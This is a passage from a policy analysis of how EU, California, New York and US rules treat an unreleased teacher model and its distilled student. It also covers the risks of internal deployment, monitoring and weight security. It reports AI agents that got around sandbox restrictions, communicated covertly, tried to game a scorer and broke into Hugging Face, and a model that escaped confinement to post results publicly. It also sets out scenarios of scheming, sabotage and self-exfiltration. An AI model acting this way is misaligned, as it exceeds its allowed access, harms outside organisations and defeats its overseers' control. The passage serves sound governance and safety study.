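S exceeds the threshold once the compute used to generate the data is counted. Recital 111 of the Act counts computation for activities meant to improve a model before deployment, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the same list in its account of the Commission's method. S's total is therefore at least 10²⁵ + 10²⁴, or 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is 10% over the threshold.

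It is less clear whether T's own training also counts. In *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge interprets the guidelines to mean that a distilled model's total includes the compute of the original. That would raise S's total to 2.11 × 10²⁶. But PPC Land describes the rule as covering computation that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, and T's training updated T's parameters, not S's. The broader reading suits a compressed copy, which is the original model with less precise numbers, better than it suits a new model trained on another model's text. Under that reading, the total for a student with a dozen teachers would include the training compute of all twelve.

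S is over the threshold whether or not T's training is counted. A student half the size of S would be over it only if T's training is counted, since its total would be 6 × 10²⁴ operations without that training and 2.06 × 10²⁶ with it.

A company can also contest the presumption, since compute determines only who has to make the argument, and S's 40 points would help its case.

### The Code of Practice and "similarly safe or safer" models

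Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed, called the safe reference model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, explains that a company which has demonstrated the safety of Opus, the largest of Anthropic's three sizes of model, need not start from scratch with Sonnet if it applies similar protections.

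The reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or it has gone through the Code's full risk assessment. In the second case the company must have found its risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the EU's regulator.
2. The company knows enough about how the model is built, what it can do, how it tends to behave and what safeguards it has. The Code takes this for granted with a company's own models.
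3. The company has no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three more:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, give or take a negligible margin.
3. The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, behavior or safeguards that could reasonably raise the risk.

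The comparison is separate for each kind of risk, so a model might qualify for biology but not for hacking. A model that qualifies does not need independent outside evaluation, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The company also does not have to publish a summary of its safety report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

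S easily passes the benchmark condition if T is the reference model. The company would first have to put T through the full assessment, which the Act may not otherwise require, so the condition gives companies some incentive to test teacher models properly. But T's risks may be acceptable only because access is limited to a few dozen vetted employees, while S will be released to the public. Wider access could raise the risk even though S is the weaker model, so a careful company should not conclude that S is safe to release because T is safe under restricted access.

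The company could instead pick an older public model that scored 45 and was unrelated to T. None of the conditions requires the company to consider which model taught S. T's score of 70 matters only if the company itself judges that S's training is a known difference that could raise the risk.

### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model, meaning a broadly trained general-purpose one, whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. T meets this definition as soon as it exists. But a developer must publish a transparency report, the law's largest set of public disclosures, only when it deploys a frontier model, which means making the model available to a third party.

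The law has other duties that do reach T. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover:

- how the company reviews risks before it uses a frontier model "extensively internally";
- how it protects unreleased weights;
- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

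The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks of using its models internally, every three months by default. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

California's definition of catastrophic risk is broader than the companies' own rules for internal models. It includes expert-level help with biological weapons, and it covers risks from developing or storing a model as well as from using or deploying it. Anthropic's rules require it to report on an internal model only for misalignment and automated research, so T's biological ability could be missing from its Risk Reports and still belong in its California framework. The framework may contain little detail about that ability, because the law requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each topic but lets the company set the thresholds. The state can then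 hold the company to what it wrote.

The student model, S, used a tenth of the training compute needed to meet California's threshold. The statute counts compute from the original training run and from any later material changes the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It doesn't mention synthetic data, and even if the compute used to generate that data counted, S would reach only 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

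The words about a preceding model have the odd consequence that the law could cover one version of S and not another with identical scores. If the company makes S by pruning, which means cutting parts out of T and retraining what is left, S is a modified T. T's 2 × 10²⁶ operations then count toward S's total, and S is a frontier model. If the company instead trains fresh weights on T's answers, it has not modified T, and S falls outside the law.

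Legislators knew they were leaving smaller models out. A California State Assembly analysis lists the exclusion of foundation models below the compute threshold among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The law's findings state that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

### New York's deleted distillation clause

New York nearly enacted a law that explicitly covered student models. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The definition also included any model made "by applying knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the student's own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

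The bill measured cost at average cloud prices for the final training run. Suppose a rented GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour. At those rates, training S takes about 7 million GPU-hours and costs about $17 million, and training T costs about $350 million. Both costs are well above their thresholds.

The bill might still not have covered S. It defined knowledge distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A company could argue that a model scoring 40 points does not have capabilities similar to one scoring 70. The argument has some force, but it would exempt a student from scrutiny because of a test score that the scrutiny is supposed to check. Lawyers could also have disputed whether the definition included on-policy distillation, in which the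 student learns from its own attempts, since it is a borderline case of supervised learning.

The bill was also unusually strict about T. It defined "deploy" to include *using* a frontier model, except to train or develop that model or to evaluate frontier models. Employees who wrote code with T would therefore have deployed it. Read literally, the definition also covered a company that used T to generate training data for S, because that is neither training T nor evaluating a model. The bill also required the developer's safety protocol to describe tests of whether the model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, which is nearly how a dangerous teacher would be used.

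None of this is in the law as amended. The governor signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after negotiating amendments that she signed on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the whole original article with one modeled on California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendment removed both the distillation clause and the cost threshold. "Deploy" now means supplying a model to a third party, as in California.

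The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has the same 10²⁶ threshold and internal-use duties as SB 53, so it will cover T but not S, as long as the company develops or runs T at least partly in New York. It gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own framework, and up to $3 million after that. Starting in 2028, the office in charge must publish a yearly report with any updates it recommends to the law, and it could use that report to recommend restoring the distillation clause.

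### Early access for the US government

A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Access on these terms depends on a planned release. The company can count back 30 days from the student model's release, if that model is advanced enough to interest the government, but the teacher model has no release date.

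The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government has other ways to put pressure on developers. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. These interventions also concerned models that were already released or about to be. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so a private arrangement covering internal models is possible, though nothing in the published terms requires one.

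### Models T and S under each law

| Law | T's total | Does it cover T? | S's total | Does it cover S? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (above 10²⁵) | 2 × 10²⁶ | Only if internal use puts T on the market | 1.1 × 10²⁵, or 2.11 × 10²⁶ with T's training | Yes, by presumption |
| California SB 53 (above 10²⁶) | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes, for internal-use and security duties | 10²⁵ | No, unless the company built S from T's weights |
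| RAISE Act as first passed | 2 × 10²⁶, about $350 million | Yes, once anyone uses it | 10²⁵, about $17 million | Yes, if its capabilities are "similar or equivalent" to T's |
| RAISE Act as amended (above 10²⁶) | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes, from January 2027 | 10²⁵ | No, with the same exception as California |
| US voluntary framework | No published threshold | No, without a planned release | No published threshold | Possibly |

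European law clearly covers only the student, and California law clearly covers only the teacher. A company that operates in both places has duties for both models, but no current law requires it to present the two sets of results together. California's regulator could receive a summary of the teacher's biological risks while Europe's regulator receives a report on the student that doesn't mention the teacher.

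### Whether compute still identifies the dangerous model

The American threshold has a more basic problem than distillation, because some frontier models may fall below it. In his December 2026 article publishing Anthropic's internal scores, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) led with this statement. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quoted Kaplan as adding that many used "considerably less", and pointed to a clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training. 机器之心 traces the disclosure on social media to Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder.

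Since California also counts later training, most of the year's Claude models are apparently not frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic still publishes system cards for its new releases, though California doesn't require them for models below the threshold.

The statement is about most models, though, and the dangerous one may be the exception. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the statement could be true even if Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest line, used more than 10²⁶ operations. If they did, the threshold still covers the models that matter most, but it misses many that would have led the field a year earlier.

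The law may not cover these models for long. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods new in 2026 are about three times as efficient. On those figures, a model of the same ability would now need only 10²⁶ operations, and the law would not cover it because it applies only above 10²⁶. Both figures are an outsider's estimates, but any threefold gain in efficiency would have this effect on a model of that size.

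Lawmakers could periodically lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. Distillation needs a different fix, because the missing compute was actually used but is counted toward another model. To cover S based on its own compute, California would have to set the threshold below 10²⁵, which would also cover many models unrelated to any dangerous one. New York's deleted clause addressed the problem more directly by taking into account the link from teacher to student. Nesov also suggests that Claude Opus 4.8 might have been trained partly by distillation from Mythos 5, which would make it a real example of a student below the threshold. That is speculation as well, and Anthropic has not confirmed it.

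Still, compute does identify T. The teacher in the example is the more dangerous model and the one above every threshold, and a teacher strong enough to worry about will usually have taken a lot of compute to train. Compute is also practical. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definition of a frontier model. It has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Capability tests do poorly on the first criterion because nobody can test a model before it exists. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability but considers a compute threshold the most suitable approach at present.

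OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies pace themselves by pretraining loss instead, and Kaplan's article was a reply to him. Pretraining loss measures how well a raw model predicts text, so it would reflect gains in efficiency that a count of operations misses. Kaplan notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. For the same reason, a threshold based on pretraining loss would probably cover T but not S. If S learned its biology from T's answers after pretraining, that learning would not change its pretraining loss.

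## Dangers of a teacher that is never released

A model trained with a great deal of compute is likely to be capable, but it may never hurt anyone if it stays on its developer's servers. The case for testing T itself, and not only S, therefore starts from harms that need no release. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some severe harms can happen while a model is available only inside the company that made it.
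2. A teacher can have the abilities those harms require when its student does not.
3. Tests of the student would not reveal those abilities.
4. The company should therefore test the teacher before using it internally.

METR made much of this argument in a January 2025 essay, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. The essay described how an AI agent used internally might sabotage further AI research, copy its own weights off the company's hardware, or gather human supporters by persuasion or coercion. Some of this could happen during training, before there is a finished model to test. METR criticized the practice of testing a model shortly before launch because that is too late to catch such behavior. If a company tests models only before launch, a teacher it never launches would not be tested at all.

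METR compared AI developers with researchers who study dangerous pathogens and developers of nuclear technology, who must take strong security measures long before anyone deploys their work. The comparison only partly fits, because a stored model does nothing until someone runs or steals it, whereas a pathogen can leak from a laboratory that has stopped studying it. Apart from theft, the danger from the teacher depends on what the company does with it.

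*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use exclusively for the organization that developed it. By that definition, T is internally deployed even if it only writes training examples for S. Anthropic's policy leaves unclear whether such use counts as internal deployment. An internal system may also have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than a public one, and the company may assign it AI research, the company's most valuable work. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use a growing number of systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems are in service.

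Stix and colleagues describe two scenarios. In the first, a company unknowingly gives research work to a scheming system, one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developer does not share. As the system takes over more of the research, it gains access and resources without anyone noticing. In the second, internal AI speeds up research so much that the company accumulates great power unobserved, which could eventually disrupt democratic institutions even if the model never misbehaves. Both scenarios are illustrations, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know little about how companies use AI internally. They also do not cover misuse by employees.

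### Three uses of a teacher

A company can use an unreleased teacher model to write training data, grade other models' work, or do research as an agent with access to tools. These uses carry different dangers.

A teacher that writes training data answers questions with text, so an employee who controls the questions could ask for weapon instructions, though few people need that control. The teacher could also sabotage later models by writing subtly flawed examples, such as code with a hidden weakness, and a misaligned teacher might pass on traits in less visible ways. Nobody could read all of its output. If the teacher had 288 billion active parameters, like Meta's Behemoth, the 10²⁴ operations that the company spent on generating examples would produce about 1.7 trillion tokens, at the usual estimate of two operations per active parameter per token.

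A grader returns only a score, but in reinforcement learning that score determines what the student learns. If T consistently gave slightly higher scores to answers with a certain flaw, training would push S toward the flaw, and a reviewer would have no faulty example to find. The company might also have T grade S's safety tests, and a bad grader could make S look safer than it is. Stix and colleagues think that small, specialized internal systems seldom pose severe risks, but they make an exception for models that monitor other models, which is similar to grading.

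As a research agent, T can read and change the company's code, run experiments and perhaps start training runs. This access makes every harm in the argument possible, including a large acceleration of AI research, to which the other two uses contribute only indirectly.

| Use of T | Misuse by insiders | Sabotage of later models | Accelerated AI research | Unauthorized action during tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
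| Writing training data | Possible for staff who control the questions | Through flawed examples | Indirectly, through better students | Only if testers give T tools |
| Grading other models | Unlikely while T returns only scores | Through biased scores | Indirectly, through better students | Only if testers give T tools |
| Research agent with tools | Possible for anyone with access | Through code, data and experiments | Directly | Possible |

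A company can change how it uses the teacher without retraining it. If the company connects a teacher that was writing training examples to a code repository, the same weights become a research agent, and an assessment that assumed the first use no longer applies.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on safety documentation for training touch on the first two uses. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to be able to easily identify every downstream use of a misaligned model, so they can undo the effects of its output. The article's own examples of such uses are data generation and grading. If the company discovered in July that T had been misaligned since May, it would need a record of every model T had taught or graded in between.

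### The Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began reinforcement learning runs for several research models that it did not intend to release. One of them, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls Internal Model 1, later became the main driver of an intrusion into Hugging Face. The models worked as agents inside isolated virtual computers, and in many of them OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents. Some agents found ways around both restrictions and began leaving messages for one another.

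An internal team noticed some of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert about it on June 27, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. On July 5, after an outage, the security team opened an incident. It closed the route it knew about and later rebuilt the affected service. Cybersecurity tests resumed before the security leaders understood how much the agents had been communicating.

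One test had 898 hacking problems, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. By July 8, agents that were stuck had found a new way to contact one another, and within days they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI asked two safety research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behavior. The two organizations found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that 700 agents had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents could already produce the answers by cheating. They were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could make those answers look legitimate. This didn't help them, because OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to pass.

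Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until July 20.

GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's strongest public model, played a smaller part. In July, Fortune (2026) described the other model as more powerful than Sol, and in August OpenAI called it comparable in scale to Sol. Both can be correct, since models of similar scale can differ in ability, but a legal threshold based on scale would probably have treated both models alike.

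On August 7, in a separate disclosure titled *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

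On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted that run on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, which it summarized as an ability the model has "with the right tools and access". OpenAI named two routes to severe harm, malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model, and noted that the second exists during internal development as well as after release.

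The incident is good evidence that an unreleased model can harm outsiders. Internal Model 1 was the main cause of a real break-in at another company, and a rule triggered by release would never have covered the model because OpenAI never meant to release it. The damage was far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but the Astra finding suggests that a later incident could be worse, because the finding concerns a more capable model.

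Neither event is direct evidence about teachers, because OpenAI has not said that Internal Model 1 or Astra taught another model. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident. It was also going to be released to customers, whereas the company in the example never releases T. Both models were dangerous because they could act with tools, so they resemble a T that does research much more than a T that writes examples for S.

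### Misuse by employees and action by the model

Google DeepMind says that baseline controls, the ordinary measures a company applies to its own staff, are enough to deal with insiders. For human misuse, this is a serious objection to the first premise, because a company can record everything its employees ask the model. OpenAI's account of the 2026 incident also includes no malicious employee.

The objection is weaker for a model that could replace scarce weapons specialists, because one determined employee might be enough to cause harm. OpenAI now filters its own employees' requests much as it filters the public's, which suggests it has become less willing to rely on baseline controls.

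These controls protect poorly against a model that acts on its own. People at OpenAI saw warning signs in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, and each time the work continued or soon resumed. The company monitored its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out while working, in most internal coding and in many training runs, but not in the tests where the incident occurred. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after learning what the monitors needed to detect.

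OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a newsletter that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic responded to OpenAI's pause by arguing that its own guardrails prevent the kind of behavior that might require one. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their models accessed real organizations' systems during evaluations.

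A company can test its controls by having someone attack them. In 2026 METR placed a tester inside Anthropic for three weeks. The podcast host Rob Wiblin explained in May that the tester's task was to imagine being an evil version of Anthropic's Claude and work out how to launch a rogue AI deployment inside the company without being caught. Such an exercise can reveal weak points, but to judge whether its defenses are strong enough for T, the company also has to know what T can do. The argument from baseline controls therefore depends partly on the tests it is supposed to make unnecessary.

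### A teacher without tools

The second premise is easy to accept for scores, since T has 70 points and S has 40, but a higher score alone does not make T dangerous. If T can only return text, it cannot break into a server, however much it knows about hacking, and OpenAI's summary of the Critical level depends on tools and access. A company that uses T only to write examples could argue that T's abilities cannot be used to cause harm in practice.

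This objection largely succeeds for hacking and other actions in the world. Internal Model 1 escaped from environments that should have confined it, but its agents could run code, which a text-only T cannot do. However, the company would have to keep T text-only. If an engineer later connected T to the company's systems to help with a deadline, nobody would know how dangerous that was unless someone had already tested T.

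The objection fails for biology because the harmful output is text. T's 70 points in the example measure biological knowledge, which a person could use by reading T's answers. Removing T's tools also does not prevent sabotage through training data or grades, because T needs only the access it has for its ordinary work.

### What the student's results leave out

Suppose the company tested only S and tried to infer T's abilities from the result. A high score would be a warning about T, since a teacher usually has most of the abilities it passes on. A low score would be much less informative, since S might score 40 because T scores only 45, or because T scores 90 but S is too small to learn most of what T knows.

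If the company's earlier students had typically scored 30 points below their teachers, it might guess that T scores about 70. That would be a reasonable way to decide which teachers to test first, but the company could only have learned that gap by testing earlier teachers.

Behavior is harder to infer than ability. After the incident, OpenAI built a simulated version of the test and planted targets that a model might attack instead of solving its assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests when it ran without production safeguards, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. Judging Astra by Sol's behavior would have badly overestimated its tendency to cheat, and the same method could have underestimated that tendency in a worse-behaved successor. Sol and Astra are successive models and, as far as OpenAI has disclosed, not a teacher and student, but the result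 shows how much behavior can vary between models from one developer.

A model's behavior also depends on the setting. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. Release tests examine a model roughly as customers will use it, so such tests of S would differ from T's internal use in both the model and the conditions.

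Stix and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot confidently work out an internal system's uses and risks from public evidence. A published report on S would show outsiders how S performs but give them almost no basis for judging whether T is safe to use as a research agent.

### When to test and what it costs

If the premises hold, the company should test T before employees start to rely on it. Stix and colleagues recommend that frontier safety policies explicitly cover internal deployment and require tests for scheming, and of the company's ability to control the system, before internal use begins. They also propose:

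- limits on who may use the system, depending on need;
- a board and a dedicated team to oversee internal deployment;
- documents like the system cards that accompany public releases, shared with selected staff and government agencies before internal use;
- emergency plans drawn up with governments.

One difficulty with testing T is that it keeps changing. A training run produces many checkpoints, which might differ in ability, and fully testing every one would slow research a great deal. In the Astra case, OpenAI needed 25 days, from August 7 to September 1, to get from a preliminary warning to a confirmed result, and Astra was presumably among its highest priorities.

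But OpenAI tightened security and paused some of the work on August 7, before the result was confirmed, based on a few days of evaluations. A company could do the same with T by running short tests on many checkpoints and saving the long ones for a checkpoint that does worryingly well or is about to get new tools.

Monitoring also takes computation. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI estimates the amount at roughly 20% of the computation its monitors cover, and has promised not to bill customers for it. eWeek argues that such costs will squeeze profits and make it harder for new companies to build frontier models. If T only writes examples, monitoring it would take little computation. T spent 10²⁴ operations on that work, so monitoring at OpenAI's rate would take 2 × 10²³, or a thousandth of the computation used to train T.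 A research agent that runs all day across the company needs monitoring most, and it could use far more computation, so monitoring it would take correspondingly more.

Delays probably matter more to a company than this overhead, since rivals may keep training during them. OpenAI accepted great cost and delay after the incident, and 凤凰网 reports that in late September the company announced another pause in training its latest models, as reports mounted of AI agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. Earlier tests and better monitoring might not have prevented either pause, but they are cheaper than rebuilding a research environment while the largest training run is on hold.

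Tests of T can also miss things. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work on its own for very long periods and had earlier disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests missed some of the failures that appeared once employees began using this model. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its confinement and then published the results on a public website, because the benchmark's instructions called for it. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked.

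OpenAI had restricted and monitored the model's use, so it noticed the problem and paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately, and then restored limited access. Testing T before internal use is therefore worthwhile but insufficient, and the first employees to use T should do so under close supervision.

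### Risks of the tests themselves

The Hugging Face incident happened during a dangerous-capability test. OpenAI wanted to find out how well its models could hack, so it gave them hard problems, a lot of time and weaker safeguards than it uses for customers. A policy that required such tests for every teacher would create more opportunities for accidents. A teacher that otherwise writes examples in isolation might be most dangerous when testers give it tools to see what it can do.

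This risk is a good reason to put safeguards in place before testing, and even before training, since the agents at OpenAI first got around their restrictions in training runs. It is a weaker reason to leave T untested, because employees who gave an untested T the same tools would unknowingly take the same risk with less preparation. Testers can also start with questions that need no tools, which would be enough to detect the biological knowledge in the example. They can then use simulated targets and leave the most realistic tests for last.

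OpenAI has since changed how it handles research models. 日本時事新聞 reports that a training job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the September guidelines also require someone outside the group that wrote the safety argument for a training run to look for flaws in it and write a dissenting report. The training team must respond to the report. Senior leaders then review the argument, and any one of them can veto the run.

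Tighter confinement makes testing less accurate. A model in a simulated network may recognize that it is in a test and behave better than it otherwise would, and the guidelines ask developers to track whether models do this. Astra's clean record with the planted targets would be less reassuring if Astra had recognized them as bait. Testers can measure T's knowledge of biology fairly safely and accurately in isolation, but will have more trouble predicting how T would behave with real access.

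## Theft of the teacher and copying of the student

Isolating the teacher protects outsiders only while the company holds every copy. Someone who steals the teacher's weights can run the model without the company's filters and monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. How securely the company should protect a model's weights therefore depends on what the model can do, whether or not the company releases it.

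Stealing a model is far cheaper than building one. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organization RAND (2024) cites a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief also needs to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but the weights may reveal it.

RAND expects the size of frontier models to make theft easier to notice, which gives T some natural protection. If T had two trillion parameters, roughly as many as Meta's Behemoth, and stored each in two bytes, its weights would take up 4 terabytes. A thief copying them at 10 megabytes a second would need more than four and a half days. A student with 100 billion parameters would be 200 gigabytes, and the same thief could copy it in under six hours.

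### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attacks into five classes by the resources behind them and defines a security level (SL) to match each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
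| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups on standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, and state support |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion, and infrastructure built over decades |

RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates because defending against them takes a similar investment, though insiders have much less money and start with access. RAND is less confident about SL5, the top level, than about the lower ones. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop the attacks matching its level, while for SL5 a developer could only plausibly claim to stop most of them. RAND lists 38 attack routes, including guessed passwords, bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins, and strong defenses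 against one do little against the others.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a level for each dangerous ability, and Anthropic does so for some.

| Ability | Google | Anthropic, for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with modest skills or resources make weapons of mass destruction | SL2+ | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replacing rare specialists in developing new chemical or biological weapons | No separate threshold | Roughly SL4 |
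| Greatly assisting cyberattacks | SL2+ | No separate threshold |
| Substantially accelerating AI research | SL3 | Roughly SL4, if the rate of progress doubles |
| Fully automating AI research | SL4 | Roughly SL4 |

Google added SL2+, which supplements SL2 with background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team, round-the-clock incident response and other measures against insiders and well-funded groups outside government.

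SL2+ may seem low for a model that helps people build weapons of mass destruction. Google's reason is that the people who would gain most from such help are unlikely to have the skill to steal the model. This argument is fair if the thief keeps the weights, but weaker if a more capable thief sells them or posts them online, because novices could then use them. Google accepts that a leak could be highly damaging. The argument fails for a model that helps develop new weapons, since a well-funded team might be able to both steal and use it.

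T's 70 points could therefore call for SL2+ or SL4, depending on whether T can only help novices or can also replace specialists.

Security also has to stop the model from copying itself outside the company. Google lists this as one purpose of its security measures for models that can automate research, though it notes that RAND did not design its security levels for this problem. If T were good at hacking and worked inside the company's systems, it would start with an insider's access.

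### How secure the developers are

Lisa Thiergart, a researcher who works on SL5, said in a talk titled *Security* that there is no public information on which level the leading companies have reached. She added that companies sometimes still store weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected them to move toward keeping weights only in data centers. Such extra copies are one of RAND's 38 routes, because a thief can take the file from a laptop instead of a well-guarded server.

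SL5 still seems to be a goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) is a first version of a standard for it, and IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it. In its policy, Anthropic promises "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, which suggests the company does not think existing methods are enough. A company that trained a T dangerous enough to need SL5 would probably have no proven way to achieve it.

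RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a leading model, and possibly a second, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Both companies had already given the weights to some outsiders, so neither case was a break-in to steal an in-house model like T. No theft of that kind appears to have become public since. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because the most advanced intruders usually go undiscovered for years. National security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public.

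### Comparing the expected losses

A company with a limited security budget has to decide which model to protect more strongly. One way is to compare expected losses, where the expected loss from theft is the chance of theft in a year multiplied by the harm a theft would do:

L = p · H

Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 1% for the teacher and 3% for the student, and the harm from theft is 100 units for the teacher and 20 for the student. The expected yearly losses are 0.01 × 100 = 1.0 for the teacher and 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 for the student. The teacher has the larger expected loss even though theft of the student is three times as likely.

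In general, T has the larger expected loss when p(T) · H(T) > p(S) · H(S). Dividing both sides by p(T) · H(S) gives

H(T) / H(S) > p(S) / p(T)

The theft of T must be worse than the theft of S by a larger factor than S is easier to steal. Here the theft of T is five times as harmful and S is three times as easy to steal, so the condition holds. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the company only has to compare two ratios. It still needs some idea of what T can do, so it could not apply the condition if it had tested only S.

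The result can change if the company runs S in many places, such as the data centers of several cloud providers. If a model has an independent 1% chance each year of being stolen from each place that stores it, the chance that S is stolen from at least one of n places in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. T stays in one place, so its expected loss remains 1.0.

| Places that store S | Yearly chance of theft | Expected loss for S |
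|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.59 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| 6 | 5.9% | 1.17 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.91 |

With six or more places, the expected loss is larger for S, and the case for giving it extra protection is stronger. In practice, the places would not be fully independent. If they all ran the same flawed software, one attack could succeed everywhere, but the chance of at least one theft would rise more slowly as the company added places.

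The company should also ask how much of the loss a measure would remove before paying for it. Suppose an upgrade cuts the chance of theft at one place by 80% and costs the equivalent of 0.6 units of harm. For T, it would prevent 0.8 units of harm, so it is worth buying. Upgrading all ten places that store S would prevent about 1.5 units but cost 6. Reducing the number of places from ten to three would be better, and would prevent 1.3 units.

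### Copying the student through its answers

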